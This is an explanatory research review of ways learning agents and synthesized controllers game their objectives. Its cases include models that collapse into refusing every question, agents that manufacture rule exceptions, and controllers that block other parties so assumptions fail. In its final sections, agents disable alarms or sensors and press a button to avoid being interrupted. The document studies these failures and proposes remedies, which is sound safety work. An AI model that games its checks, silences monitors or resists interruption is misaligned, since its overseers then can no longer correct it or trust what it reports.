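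Developers often add a term that penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show why this term doesn't get a model to start answering again once it has stopped. If the model answers with probability s, both the reward and the penalty change its tendency to answer in proportion to s(1 − s). That factor is 0.25 when answering and declining are equally likely. After 8,000 steps, the model answered with a probability of at most 0.00002, or about once in every 50,000 times it saw the question, so both effects were at least 12,500 times weaker than at even odds.

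Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering within ten steps and gave no answers for roughly 6,000 steps, then began answering most of the easier questions again. Che and colleagues built their mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and they tested only refusals that the model chose with its first token. The GSM8K models collapsed too, even though they could write out their working before declining, so the collapse doesn't depend on refusing with the first token. Both experiments used models from the Qwen2.5 family.

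The models in *TruthRL* didn't collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest this is because answering every question probably didn't lose points on the training set. That explanation fits Llama with retrieved documents, which was right more often than wrong before training. It fits a Qwen model without documents less well, since that model was right on 30.6% of questions and wrong on 48.1% before training. After training, it declined to answer about two thirds of the questions but was still right on 24.9%. The mild penalty of 1 may have helped prevent collapse.

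The training algorithm can also change the penalty without anyone noticing. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of responses to each question and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses decline and one answers, the answer scores +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty λ is. So once answers are rare, every penalty works like a penalty of 1. A developer who chose λ = 4.5 to get answers only above 82% confidence would be training the model to answer above 50%.

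### Keeping the model answering

Some methods vary the reward for declining to answer from question to question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, and first estimates how often the model gets each training question right. It then gives a smaller reward for declining questions that the model can usually answer. If the model declines much more often than these estimates imply, the reward for declining falls towards −1.

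Such estimates go out of date as the model learns. Wei and colleagues gave the model an extra point for declining questions it had failed before training, and the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points, which they blame on the fixed estimates. The adjustment in *To Answer or to Abstain* changes with the refusal rate during training, which should help with refusals overall, but not with a question that the model has since learned to answer.

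Telling the model the size of the penalty seems to have less effect than training on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that models trained separately for different penalties differed far more in how often they answered than a single model did when different penalties were stated in its prompt. In one of its examples, with a penalty of 1, wrong answers to a problem fell from 48.4% to 7.8% of attempts while refusals rose from 0% to 70.3%, so right answers must have become much rarer. But on another problem, wrong answers fell from 93.8% to 9.4% and right answers rose to 42.2%.

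Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline during training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It is scored on

α × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is too low. The model can't avoid being scored by staying silent.

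The weight α has to be greater than 1. Without the first term, which rewards correct answers, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrong and reports 0 scores a perfect 1. With α = 2, the value used in the paper, the first model averages 1.39 and the second still scores 1.

With this score, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 78–81% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model finished with an answer rate of 98% and an accuracy of 94%. In both cases, a separate trained readout took the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether a model would learn to report its confidence accurately in words.

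## Making an exception to the rule come true

Many rules forbid something except under stated conditions. A driver must not proceed at a red light, but may turn right if it is safe. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses this example and treats the right-turn rule as a permission that overrides the prohibition.

"Do not do X unless E" means "if E does not hold, do not do X". The trigger is the absence of E, so an agent removes it by making E true, as the cooking robot would by splashing brandy into every pan. The agent can then do X and keep whatever reward X brings.

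Suppose X earns x points, doing it unlawfully loses L, and bringing about E costs e. The agent's options are worth

- 0 if it leaves X alone,
- x − L if it breaks the rule,
- x − e if it makes the exception true first.

The last option is best whenever e is smaller than both x and L, so here too, increasing the penalty does not help once L exceeds e.

In Neufeld's system, a program that proves theorems about obligations checks the agent's actions during training. If the program can prove from the current facts that the rules forbid an action, the agent receives a punishment. An exception to the rule blocks the proof and so prevents the punishment. The program uses only the present state, so an exception that the agent itself arranged also blocks the proof.

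### Pac-Man and the orange ghosts

Researchers who study rules for learning agents often use Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats food pellets in a maze while ghosts wander around. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can briefly eat the ghosts for extra points. An agent that obeys a rule against eating ghosts gives up those points.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a version of Pac-Man, based on earlier work by Neufeld and others, in which the rule against eating ghosts has an exception. Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating ghosts still earns points, so Pac-Man gains by approaching orange ghosts, although the exception was meant for emergencies.

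*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, uses a game in which a ghost is worth 200 points and each step loses 1 point. A 20-step detour to an orange ghost would therefore bring a net gain of 180 points.

Alcaraz argues from the incentives and reports no game in which Pac-Man did this. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler in which Pac-Man was always allowed to eat blue ghosts but never orange ones. Agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, out of a possible two, and only 0.05 orange ones. Agents trained with another algorithm, PPO, ate only 0.73 blue ghosts, probably because they had trouble telling the two colours apart. The permission didn't depend on anything the agents did, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would act to bring it about.

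### A taxi that waited for evening

In Alcaraz's experiment, a simulated taxi learned to bring about an exception. It had to collect a passenger on a ten-by-ten grid and drive to a building. It was not allowed to exceed the speed limit unless it was late, and it counted as late whenever it carried a passenger in the evening. The taxi lost 1 point for each slow step and half a point for each fast step. In one version of the task, it lost no points for steps until the passenger was on board.

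After two million training steps on that version, the taxi no longer hurried to the passenger. It waited for evening, when it could drive fast, and finished without a violation. Its return was 140.5 points. Collecting the passenger earned 45 points and the delivery 100, and the missing 4.5 is consistent with a drive of nine fast steps at half a point each. Nine slow steps, at a point each, would have left it with 136, so waiting gained it at most 4.5 points, but waiting itself lost no points. In the original version, the taxi also lost a point for every step before the pickup, and Alcaraz reports no such waiting there.

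This taxi already gave avoiding violations absolute priority over reward. At each step it kept only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chose the one with the highest expected reward. It still waited for evening, because waiting violated no rule.

The evidence comes from one small map, but it is the behaviour of a trained agent, and the payoffs account for it.

### What counts as norm avoidance

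In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this behaviour *norm avoidance*. The agent follows the formal rule, or norm, but uses a loophole to get round the rule's purpose. Alcaraz's thesis defines norm avoidance more narrowly, in terms of exceptions.

In one of the thesis's examples, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram lingers at a stop, picks up more passengers, and becomes late. It is then allowed to speed to make up the time. If it had left on schedule, it would have arrived on time within the limit, but with fewer passengers and less reward.

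A tram that speeds while on schedule commits a *violation*. When it is late, the exception has *defeated* the norm, and a tram that speeds is *non-compliant* but commits no violation. In Alcaraz's definition, a non-compliant step under a defeated norm is norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse. There are two:

1. Something outside the agent defeated the norm, and no compliant route leads to the agent's goal.
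2. The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route there would have left the norm standing.

Alcaraz calls the definition preliminary. Read literally, it requires both excuses at once, so a car that drives onto the pavement because a fallen tree has blocked the only road would be at fault. In the thesis's test cases, either excuse is enough.

More people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and Alcaraz cites research that attributes part of the rise to a wish to get round the restrictions on going out, which allowed dog walking. People who adopted a dog for that purpose manufactured an exception, while those who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. A law against manufactured exceptions would probably also catch genuine dog lovers, and people have a right to adopt dogs whatever their motive. Alcaraz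 holds machines to a stricter standard because they have no such rights and a designer can require ideal behaviour from them.

The problem is older than learning agents. Researchers in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, discussed it in the 1990s and introduced the idea that an agent controls only some states of the world. Alcaraz's test of responsibility quantifies a similar idea.

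### Who brought the exception about

For each action a in state s, the agent learns an estimate Q_D(s, a) of whether the exception will come to hold. It runs from 0, if the exception will never hold, to −1, if it certainly will. The agent is responsible for defeating the norm if some other available action x would have made the exception less likely:

Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a).

Suppose the tram has a 10% chance of running late if it leaves now and a 90% chance if it lingers. Leaving scores −0.1 and lingering scores −0.9, so a tram that lingers is responsible for its lateness. If a power cut has stopped the whole line, both actions score −1, and the tram is not responsible because its choice makes no difference.

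The estimate does not count how long the exception holds. If it did, a tram already delayed by a power cut would seem responsible for the exception just because it took the longer of two routes.

The test counts any difference, however small. Waiting ten seconds for a passenger on crutches might raise the chance of lateness from 10% to 11%, and that is enough to make the tram responsible, even if a fallen tree then causes the entire delay. Learned estimates are also inexact, so two equally punctual actions can get slightly different scores.

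### Three priority orders

Alcaraz proposes three methods that use this test. Each ranks several quantities in strict order of priority, called a lexicographic order. The agent keeps only the actions that are best on the first quantity, compares those on the second, and continues down the list, so no amount of reward can make up for a worse result on a quantity ranked above it.

- *Lex* ranks violations first, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, then reward.
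- *Lex-C* ranks violations, self-caused non-compliance, the number of goals reached, all non-compliance, and then reward.
- *Lex-O* keeps the order of Lex-C but excuses self-caused non-compliance in some cases. The agent must have been taking the best route to a goal when it brought about the exception, and must have been able to finish that route without violations or self-caused non-compliance.

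Lex is enough to stop the tram from lingering. A tram that lingers is responsible for being late, so speeding afterwards counts as self-caused non-compliance. Lex ranks avoiding this above the reward from extra passengers, so the tram leaves on time.

Alcaraz derived six test cases from three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent defeated the norm itself, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether a second goal gives the agent a reason to defeat the norm. Two of the eight combinations cannot occur. The table shows which methods behaved as Alcaraz thinks they should:

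| Case | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Road blocked, pavement is the only way round | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Road blocked, but a longer road is open | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Household uses too little shared energy so that it may buy from the national grid | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. As in case 3, but it gives the unused energy to neighbours | no | no | no | yes |
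| 5. Tram lingers for extra passengers | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. Tram lingers at a very busy stop, and can shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Lex fails case 2 because it ignores non-compliance that the agent did not cause. The car didn't block the road, so under Lex it takes the pavement, which is quicker. Lex-C also counts non-compliance with norms that something other than the agent defeated, so it sends the car along the longer road. It ranks avoiding this non-compliance below reaching the goal, so the car still uses the pavement in case 1.

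In case 4, the household wants to help its neighbours and to store cheap energy for later. Lex and Lex-C let it share but then stop it from buying, because it made the exception true by sharing. Lex-O allows the purchase, since sharing was a goal in its own right. Alcaraz acknowledges that this is a judgement call, and recommends Lex-C to anyone who thinks the household should not buy. If it should not, Lex-C would be right in all six cases and Lex-O in five.

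### How much the six cases prove

Each case has only a handful of states, and an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. When a method had several equally good routes, Alcaraz reported the worst of them, which makes the results more convincing. But the cases come from the same analysis as the methods, so they confirm that the methods work as designed and provide little evidence of how they would perform on a task someone else built. Alcaraz did not run the methods on the grid where the taxi waited for evening.

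The reward-only agent is also a weak comparison. It has no penalty for breaking rules, and in cases 3, 4 and 6 it broke them. Case 5 was the only one where it brought about an exception in order to use it. A more useful comparison would be an agent like the taxi, which puts avoiding violations ahead of reward and has no other priorities, but the results don't include one.

Lex-C and Lex-O also depend on goal labels. Someone has to mark which steps reach a goal, and split any goal that the agent can achieve three times into three separate goals. Alcaraz suggests that other algorithms might find the goals automatically. Lex needs no labels, but gets fewer cases right.

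In the two tram cases, the labels determine whether lingering for extra passengers excuses speeding. In case 5, extra passengers only add to the reward, so lingering for them doesn't excuse it. In case 6, serving them is a labelled goal, so under Lex-O it does. The tram still keeps to the speed limit, but only because it can make up the time by shortening the next stop. If it couldn't, Lex-O would let it linger and then speed. A designer who labels "serve more passengers" as a goal at every stop would bring back the behaviour the method is meant to prevent.

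### Exceptions that agents should bring about

Some exceptions exist so that people will make them true. A building site might have the rule "do not enter unless you are wearing a helmet". A worker who puts on a helmet deliberately defeats the ban, which is what the site manager wants. This is again the difference between prevention and evasion, because the helmet removes the danger behind the rule, whereas being late does not make a tram safer at high speed.

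The responsibility test cannot distinguish the two. A robot that puts on a helmet makes the exception certain when it could have left it false, so it is responsible under the test, and entering the site counts as self-caused non-compliance. Lex and Lex-C would keep the robot outside. Lex-O would too, unless putting on the helmet served some other goal. A designer who notices the problem can avoid it by writing "wear a helmet on site" instead.

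Alcaraz raises the related difficulty of distinguishing a real exception to a norm from an obligation that merely gives way to a stronger one. Alcaraz doubts that computation can make this distinction without more expert knowledge than the three methods use, and suggests studying the agent's intentions in symbolic form.

### When risk is unavoidable

A strict order of priorities also causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler describe a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Leaving the garage always carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays parked and ignores its passenger. A designer who adopts strict priorities to stop agents from exploiting exceptions may end up with an agent that avoids the situation altogether.

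Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin, which keeps actions that are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Under a strict order, the agent picks the first. With a margin of 0.3, it can also consider the second, and picks that one for its higher reward. But an agent will use whatever margin it is given. On another map, a taxi allowed one violation took a short cut across the pavement.

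Neufeld and colleagues replace the strict order with weights. Each rule's weight is a number b raised to the power of the rule's rank. A large b comes close to a strict order, while a small one lets a big improvement on a minor rule outweigh a slight decline on a major one. In one set of Pac-Man tests, raising b slightly improved compliance with the more important rule but made compliance with the other much worse. The weights apply only to violations, so an exception that the agent had arranged would still go unpenalized. Extending the weights to self-caused non-compliance would penalize norm avoidance, but a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty.

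### Exceptions that agents create for each other

The responsibility test applies to one agent at a time. Suppose two trams share a stretch of track and each is allowed to speed only when late. If the first blocks the second, the second has an outside cause for being late, so it may speed. On the next trip they can swap roles. Alcaraz calls this collaboration an open problem because a designer who observes only one of the agents may not detect it.

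## Preventing another party from meeting the condition

Some rules apply to an agent only once another party has met a condition, and the agent can escape such a rule by preventing that party from meeting it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. If the match is going badly, the coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

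The clearest cases come from *reactive synthesis*, in which software computes a controller from a written specification, without training, and the controller is certain to satisfy that specification. The specification has the form A → G, where A is an assumption about the environment (everything outside the controller) and G is what the controller guarantees if A holds. The software treats the problem as a game and searches for a strategy that makes A → G true whatever the environment does. Because it uses no rewards or trial and error, its output shows what an exact optimiser may do with an "if A, then G" objective, without any quirks introduced by training.

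A controller wins this game if it meets the guarantee or if the assumption fails, even when the controller caused the failure. Suppose a system must grant every request at the next step, on the assumption that users make infinitely many requests but never repeat one before getting a grant. Bloem and colleagues point out that the system can satisfy this specification by granting nothing. After their first request, users must either stop making requests or repeat one before getting a grant. Either way the assumption fails, so the specification holds.

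Much of the research concerns GR(1), a class of specifications that software can handle efficiently and that list things that must never happen and things that must happen again and again. Under the usual GR(1) rules, a controller may not do anything forbidden as long as the environment respects its own prohibitions. This closes the loophole above, because the missing grant breaks the guarantee at a definite moment. If the guarantee only says that a grant must come eventually, the controller can still win by refusing every grant.

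### Two robots in a maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, demonstrate the problem in a maze of six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Robot 1's goal | Passage | Robot 2's goal |
| Bottom | Robot 2's goal and start | Passage | Robot 1's goal and start |

Walls separate the top from the bottom on the left and right, so both robots have to change rows in the middle. They can't share a cell. Each turn, robot 2 moves at most one cell, and then robot 1 sees where it went and moves.

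The software has to find a strategy that lets robot 1 keep visiting both of its corners forever. No strategy can do this if robot 2 stands in the passage permanently, so the specification assumes that robot 2 also keeps visiting its own two corners. The sensible solution is to take turns. Robot 1 waits until robot 2 has gone up through the middle and into the top right corner, then follows it up and turns left. They come back down the same way.

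The synthesis tool slugs instead returned a strategy in which robot 1 never reaches its own goal at the top left. If robot 2 sets off at once, robot 1 waits for it to reach the top row, then drives into the bottom left corner and stays there forever. If robot 2 delays, robot 1 drives into the bottom of the passage and stays there, which shuts robot 2 in its starting corner. The specification still holds in both cases because robot 2 can no longer keep visiting both of its corners.

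Majumdar and colleagues say that tools such as slugs regularly produce strategies like this. In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer also report that synthesized systems tend to work actively towards breaking the assumptions. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2018) call a specification that allows this *non-well-separated*. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language and its tools, calls this a common problem.

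Slugs does not favor blocking. The standard algorithm ranks positions by working backwards from the goal. Majumdar and colleagues show that it can give the same rank to a position from which the controller can force its way to its own goal and one from which it can only keep the environment from reaching the environment's goal. A strategy built from this ranking therefore can't reliably avoid the second kind of position.

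### Keeping the other robot's options open

Their remedy adds a requirement called *non-conflictingness*. After every finite history that can occur under the controller's strategy, the environment must still have some way of continuing that meets its assumption. In symbols,

pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A)).

Here L(f) is the set of infinite runs that can occur when the controller follows strategy f, L(A) is the set of runs in which the assumption A holds, and pfx of a set of runs is the set of all their finite beginnings. The equation means that every finite beginning of a run under f can still continue into a run in which A holds.

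The slugs strategy fails this test. Once robot 1 has settled in the bottom left corner, robot 2 cannot return there in any run that can still follow, so the history up to that point is on the left side of the equation but not on the right.

The new algorithm lets the controller wait for the environment only in positions where the controller still has a path to its own goal. This isn't always enough, because robot 1 might reach its goals while preventing robot 2 from reaching one of its own. The method then adds the neglected assumption to the controller's guarantees. This doesn't change the original condition, since "if A, then G" is true in exactly the same cases as "if A, then both A and G".

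For symbolic algorithms, which handle whole sets of positions at once, the remedy has the same theoretical bound on computation as the standard algorithm. The standard algorithm nests three repeated calculations and the new one nests four, but a general bound for d nested levels and n positions is n^⌈d/2⌉, which is n² in both cases. For algorithms that work through positions one by one, the new method has a worse bound than the standard one.

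In practice it was slower and produced much larger strategies. Majumdar and colleagues enlarged the maze and measured both algorithms:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard: states | Standard: time | Non-conflicting: states | Non-conflicting: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
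| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

The reported slowdown is about ten times, though it was more than thirty in the widest maze. Every strategy in the "standard" columns blocks robot 2.

They then let robot 2 move two cells at a time and jump over robot 1, so robot 1 could no longer block it. The standard algorithm now returned strategies that performed the intended task, and in the 3 × 20 maze its strategy grew from 64 states to 3,926. Blocking takes far fewer states than taking turns. A learning agent might therefore find blocking first, much as the FrozenLake agents with a sparse reward tended to settle on the route that avoided the rule, but the maze experiment doesn't test this.

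### Why a single run can't show it

Non-conflictingness is a property of a whole strategy. Majumdar and colleagues show this with a small graph in which the environment can reach its goal from every position, so the requirement holds. One possible run circles through three positions forever and never reaches the goal. If we delete all the other runs, the requirement fails. A rule applied to each run separately would still hold, because the remaining run had already satisfied it. So no formula about individual runs can express non-conflictingness.

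Suppose a recording of the maze shows robot 1 in the bottom left corner and robot 2 in the top right, both standing still until the end. Robot 1 may be blocking, or it may be waiting, ready to leave as soon as robot 2 steps into the passage, which robot 2 never does. Both strategies produce the same recording because they differ only in what robot 1 would have done if robot 2 had stepped into the passage.

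A longer recording may not help. If robot 2 steps into the passage and back a hundred times while robot 1 stays put, robot 1's strategy could still be to leave the hundred and first time. A single recording is conclusive only when the damage is irreversible. If robot 1 had bricked up the passage, neither robot's plans would matter.

### From single runs to rewards

Majumdar and colleagues don't discuss rewards, so the following point about learning agents is an inference. If a reward is computed from one episode at a time, the waiting robot and the blocking robot get the same score whenever their episodes look the same. Robot 1 therefore can't get extra reward for leaving open a route that robot 2 never tried.

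A robot can still learn to leave the route open from some rewards of this kind, because training maximises average reward over many episodes, and robot 2 may try the route in some of them.

If robot 2 moves at random, the average can separate the two kinds of strategy completely. Assume that there are finitely many positions, that robot 1 has a finite memory, and that robot 2 takes each of its legal moves with some fixed probability above zero. If robot 1's strategy is non-conflicting, robot 2 can always still reach each of its corners. Say that doing so takes at most n moves and has a probability of at least δ. The chance that robot 2 still hasn't arrived after k stretches of n moves is then at most

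(1 − δ)^k,

which shrinks to zero as k grows. Robot 2 therefore keeps reaching both corners with probability 1. If the strategy is conflicting, some history that shuts robot 2 out has a probability above zero, and the assumption fails at least that often. A reward of 1 for every run in which the assumption holds averages exactly 1 for non-conflicting strategies and less than 1 for all others.

So the impossibility result for single runs doesn't carry over to average rewards. But the random case relies on conditions that real training may not meet:

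- Real episodes end. With n = 10 and δ = 0.1, robot 2 may fail to arrive within 200 moves up to 12% of the time, even if robot 1 does nothing wrong.
- Robot 2 has to try. If it attempts the trip in one episode out of 500, a 10-point penalty for blocking lowers the average return by only 0.02 points, and robot 1 may gain more than that by not having to wait.
- The partner in use has to resemble the partner in training. A robot that trained with a partner that never came back down has had no reason to learn to make way.

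Optimizing against a random partner also doesn't give the guarantee that synthesis offers. Bloem and colleagues note that a strategy can be optimal against a random environment and still lose to a hostile one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study "modal" tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does, such as the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. They prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies just as the modal task does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. Building the reward for one environment can require listing every state from which the agent can return to its starting state, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work without such detailed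 knowledge.

For robot 1, a new partner is a new environment, so this fits the third condition above. But the theorem doesn't cover non-conflictingness, because Skalse and Abate's modal rewards depend only on what the environment makes possible, whereas non-conflictingness also depends on what the agent will do. A penalty for entering positions from which robot 2 can't reach its corner would never apply to robot 1 when it parks, because robot 1 could always drive away.

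### Four goals for a controller

Non-conflictingness solves only part of the problem that Bloem and colleagues describe. They set out four goals for a good controller:

- *Be Correct*: meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- *Don't be Lazy*: meet them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- *Never Give Up*: if the worst case is hopeless, still try, since the worst case may not happen.
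- *Cooperate*: allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

None of the eleven approaches in their survey achieves all four. By the same criteria, a non-conflicting controller is correct, and it cooperates in the weaker sense that it lets the other party meet the condition without helping. It can still be lazy. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once and may stop serving all of them when the 101st appears. Non-conflictingness doesn't forbid this if the system didn't cause the extra plane to arrive. It also doesn't help a controller keep trying in a hopeless case. If no non-conflicting strategy exists, the algorithm only reports that, and Majumdar and colleagues leave the search for a "minimally violating" strategy to future work.

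Bloem and colleagues also compare the payoffs behind the standard and the cooperative view. The numbers only indicate an order of preference:

| What happens | Standard (A → G) | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| A and G both fail | 1 | 0 |
| A holds, G fails | 0 | 0.25 |
| A fails, G holds | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and G both hold | 1 | 1 |

The slugs strategy gets the maximum score under the standard payoffs, but under the cooperative ones it scores 0 because both robots fail. Changing the payoffs isn't enough to make a tool that considers only the worst case select taking turns over blocking. If robot 2 stands in the passage for ever, robot 1 scores 0 even if it takes turns, which is no better than blocking. A learner that maximises its average score would take turns, provided that its partner usually does too.

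Non-conflictingness also assumes that robot 2 is flexible enough to use whichever route robot 1 leaves open, while it is open. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a robot 2 that has to return to the bottom left to recharge its battery before it can go to the top right. If robot 1 has already moved into the passage behind it, robot 2 can't get back to its charger, even though robot 1's strategy is non-conflicting.

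### Later work

Other researchers have kept the idea but changed what the controller must leave its environment able to do. In an *obliging game*, the controller must achieve its own goal against any opponent and also leave the opponent able to cooperate towards a second goal. Majumdar and colleagues point out that this is harder to win, because the controller must still meet its goal when the assumption fails. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) reduces a related control theory problem to such games, and *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) lowers the known upper bounds on solution time and strategy size. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) compute controllers that don't prevent any assumption from holding, even where the specification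 allows it.

A designer can also choose an assumption that the controller cannot defeat. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) require an assumption to constrain only the environment, so that the environment can meet it whatever the system does. The assumption in the maze example fails this requirement unless robot 2 can jump. Bloem and colleagues consider a similar condition rather strong, and it would exclude many ordinary situations in which two parties share a space.

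In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) test whether a specification permits blocking. They keep its assumptions but replace the controller's requirements with one that nothing can satisfy. A controller can then win only by making an assumption fail, so if the slugs software still finds a winning strategy, the original specification permits blocking. They built this test into a system that uses slugs to compute controllers for robots, including a quadcopter.

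They also check each finished strategy for dead ends. One way of writing the rules for retrying failed actions produced strategies that satisfied the specification but could trap the robot in a loop where it would never reach its goal. Their software does not build a controller when it confirms such a trap. Conner and colleagues say these checks don't establish non-conflictingness, so a strategy that passes them may still block another party from meeting the condition.

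There is much less evidence about learned controllers. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives each agent its own guarantee and its own assumptions about the others, then trains it with minimax-Q to handle the worst the others might do. Two agents in a grid world learned policies that satisfied their specifications. This is encouraging, but as with the simulated ships, one would also have to check how often each agent's assumptions held.

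*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way to repair broken assumptions during operation. A shield, computed from a GR(1) specification, restricts what a learning agent may do. When the environment breaks an assumption, a program weakens that assumption to fit what happened and computes a new shield. If no controller could meet the guarantees under the weaker assumption, the program weakens the guarantees too, so an agent able to provoke such a violation might end up with weaker guarantees to meet. The method could miss blocking like that in the maze, because the repair starts from a finite record of a violation, and no finite record can prove that robot 2 will never get back to its corner.

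## Disabling the sensor, monitor or test that reports a failure

An agent can prevent an event by blocking another party, or it can let the event happen and remove whatever reports it. The cooking robot does the second when it takes the battery out of the smoke alarm. The penalty depends on the alarm and not on the fire, so the robot gets full reward as long as the alarm stays silent.

Suppose careless cooking starts a fire one evening in ten, the alarm detects nine fires out of ten, and each detected fire loses the robot 100 points. On an average evening the robot loses

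- 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 points if it cooks carelessly,
- 3 points if it cooks slowly on low heat, which prevents every fire,
- 1 point if it spends time taking out the battery and then cooks carelessly.

Taking out the battery is the robot's best option. A better alarm doesn't change this if the robot can still disconnect it. With a perfect alarm, careless cooking with the alarm connected loses 10 points instead of 9, but the other two figures stay the same.

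A designer can change which option scores best by penalizing silence from the alarm. Suppose the alarm sends an all-clear signal every evening that it works and detects no fire, and the robot loses 100 points whenever the signal is missing. The robot then loses 101 points if it takes out the battery, so cooking on low heat becomes the best option, provided that the robot can't fake the signal.

### Closed eyes and missing bumpers

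The best-known examples of disabled sensors are weak evidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and could earn that reward by closing its eyes. More generally, a robot can check the state of an office only through imperfect sensors, so designers often reward what the sensors register.

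Capping the reward doesn't stop an agent from disabling its sensor. A cap rules out strategies that depend on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, but a robot that closes its eyes earns only as much as one that keeps them open in a spotless office, so any cap low enough to reduce the first robot's reward would also reduce the second's.

In principle, a designer can always write a reward equivalent to the true objective using only the robot's actions and observations. This reward would depend on what the robot's whole history implies about the office. If the robot saw five messes, cleaned two and then turned off its camera, the reward would still count three messes, plus any that people had probably made since. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that such rewards are often too hard to use because they involve long, complicated dependencies.

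A story that spread in 2023, about a simulated military drone that attacked its operator for calling off its strikes, described a thought experiment that nobody had run as a simulation.

In a tweet, a user posting as Custard Smingleigh reported connecting a neural network to a Roomba, rewarding it for speed and penalising it when its bumper sensors registered a hit. According to the tweet, the robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. This is plausible, because reversing removed the penalty without slowing the robot down. But the tweet doesn't give the number of runs or the number of collisions in either direction, so readers have to take the author's word for both the behaviour and its cause.

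Leike and colleagues tested a similar idea in a gridworld where an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent earns reward for each plant that looks watered. On one square, the agent can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to use the bucket.

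An agent that spends a whole 100-step episode under the bucket earns the maximum reward, but only about 5% of the plants that were wet at the start stay wet until the end, since each has a 97% chance of staying wet at each step (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The hidden performance function counts only the plants that are actually wet. From its reward alone, the agent can't distinguish the bucket from a sprinkler system, which would also make every plant look watered.

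This is much better evidence than the tweet, because the researchers knew the true state of every plant. But it doesn't show how often agents fail to find the bucket during training, because the researchers ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs.

### A button that prevents interruption

An agent can also disable a mechanism people use to stop it. In Leike and colleagues' 2017 off-switch gridworld, a robot crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step for at most 100 steps. Its route goes through a narrow corridor where people often need to stop it to keep it from hitting workers. In half of the episodes, an interruption there holds the robot in place until the episode ends. The robot can prevent this by taking a longer route and stepping on a button.

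Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button adds 4. A robot that ignores the button gets 42 points half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −29. A robot that presses the button gets 38 every time. Even with the 4 points lost to the detour, pressing the button raises the average return by 67.

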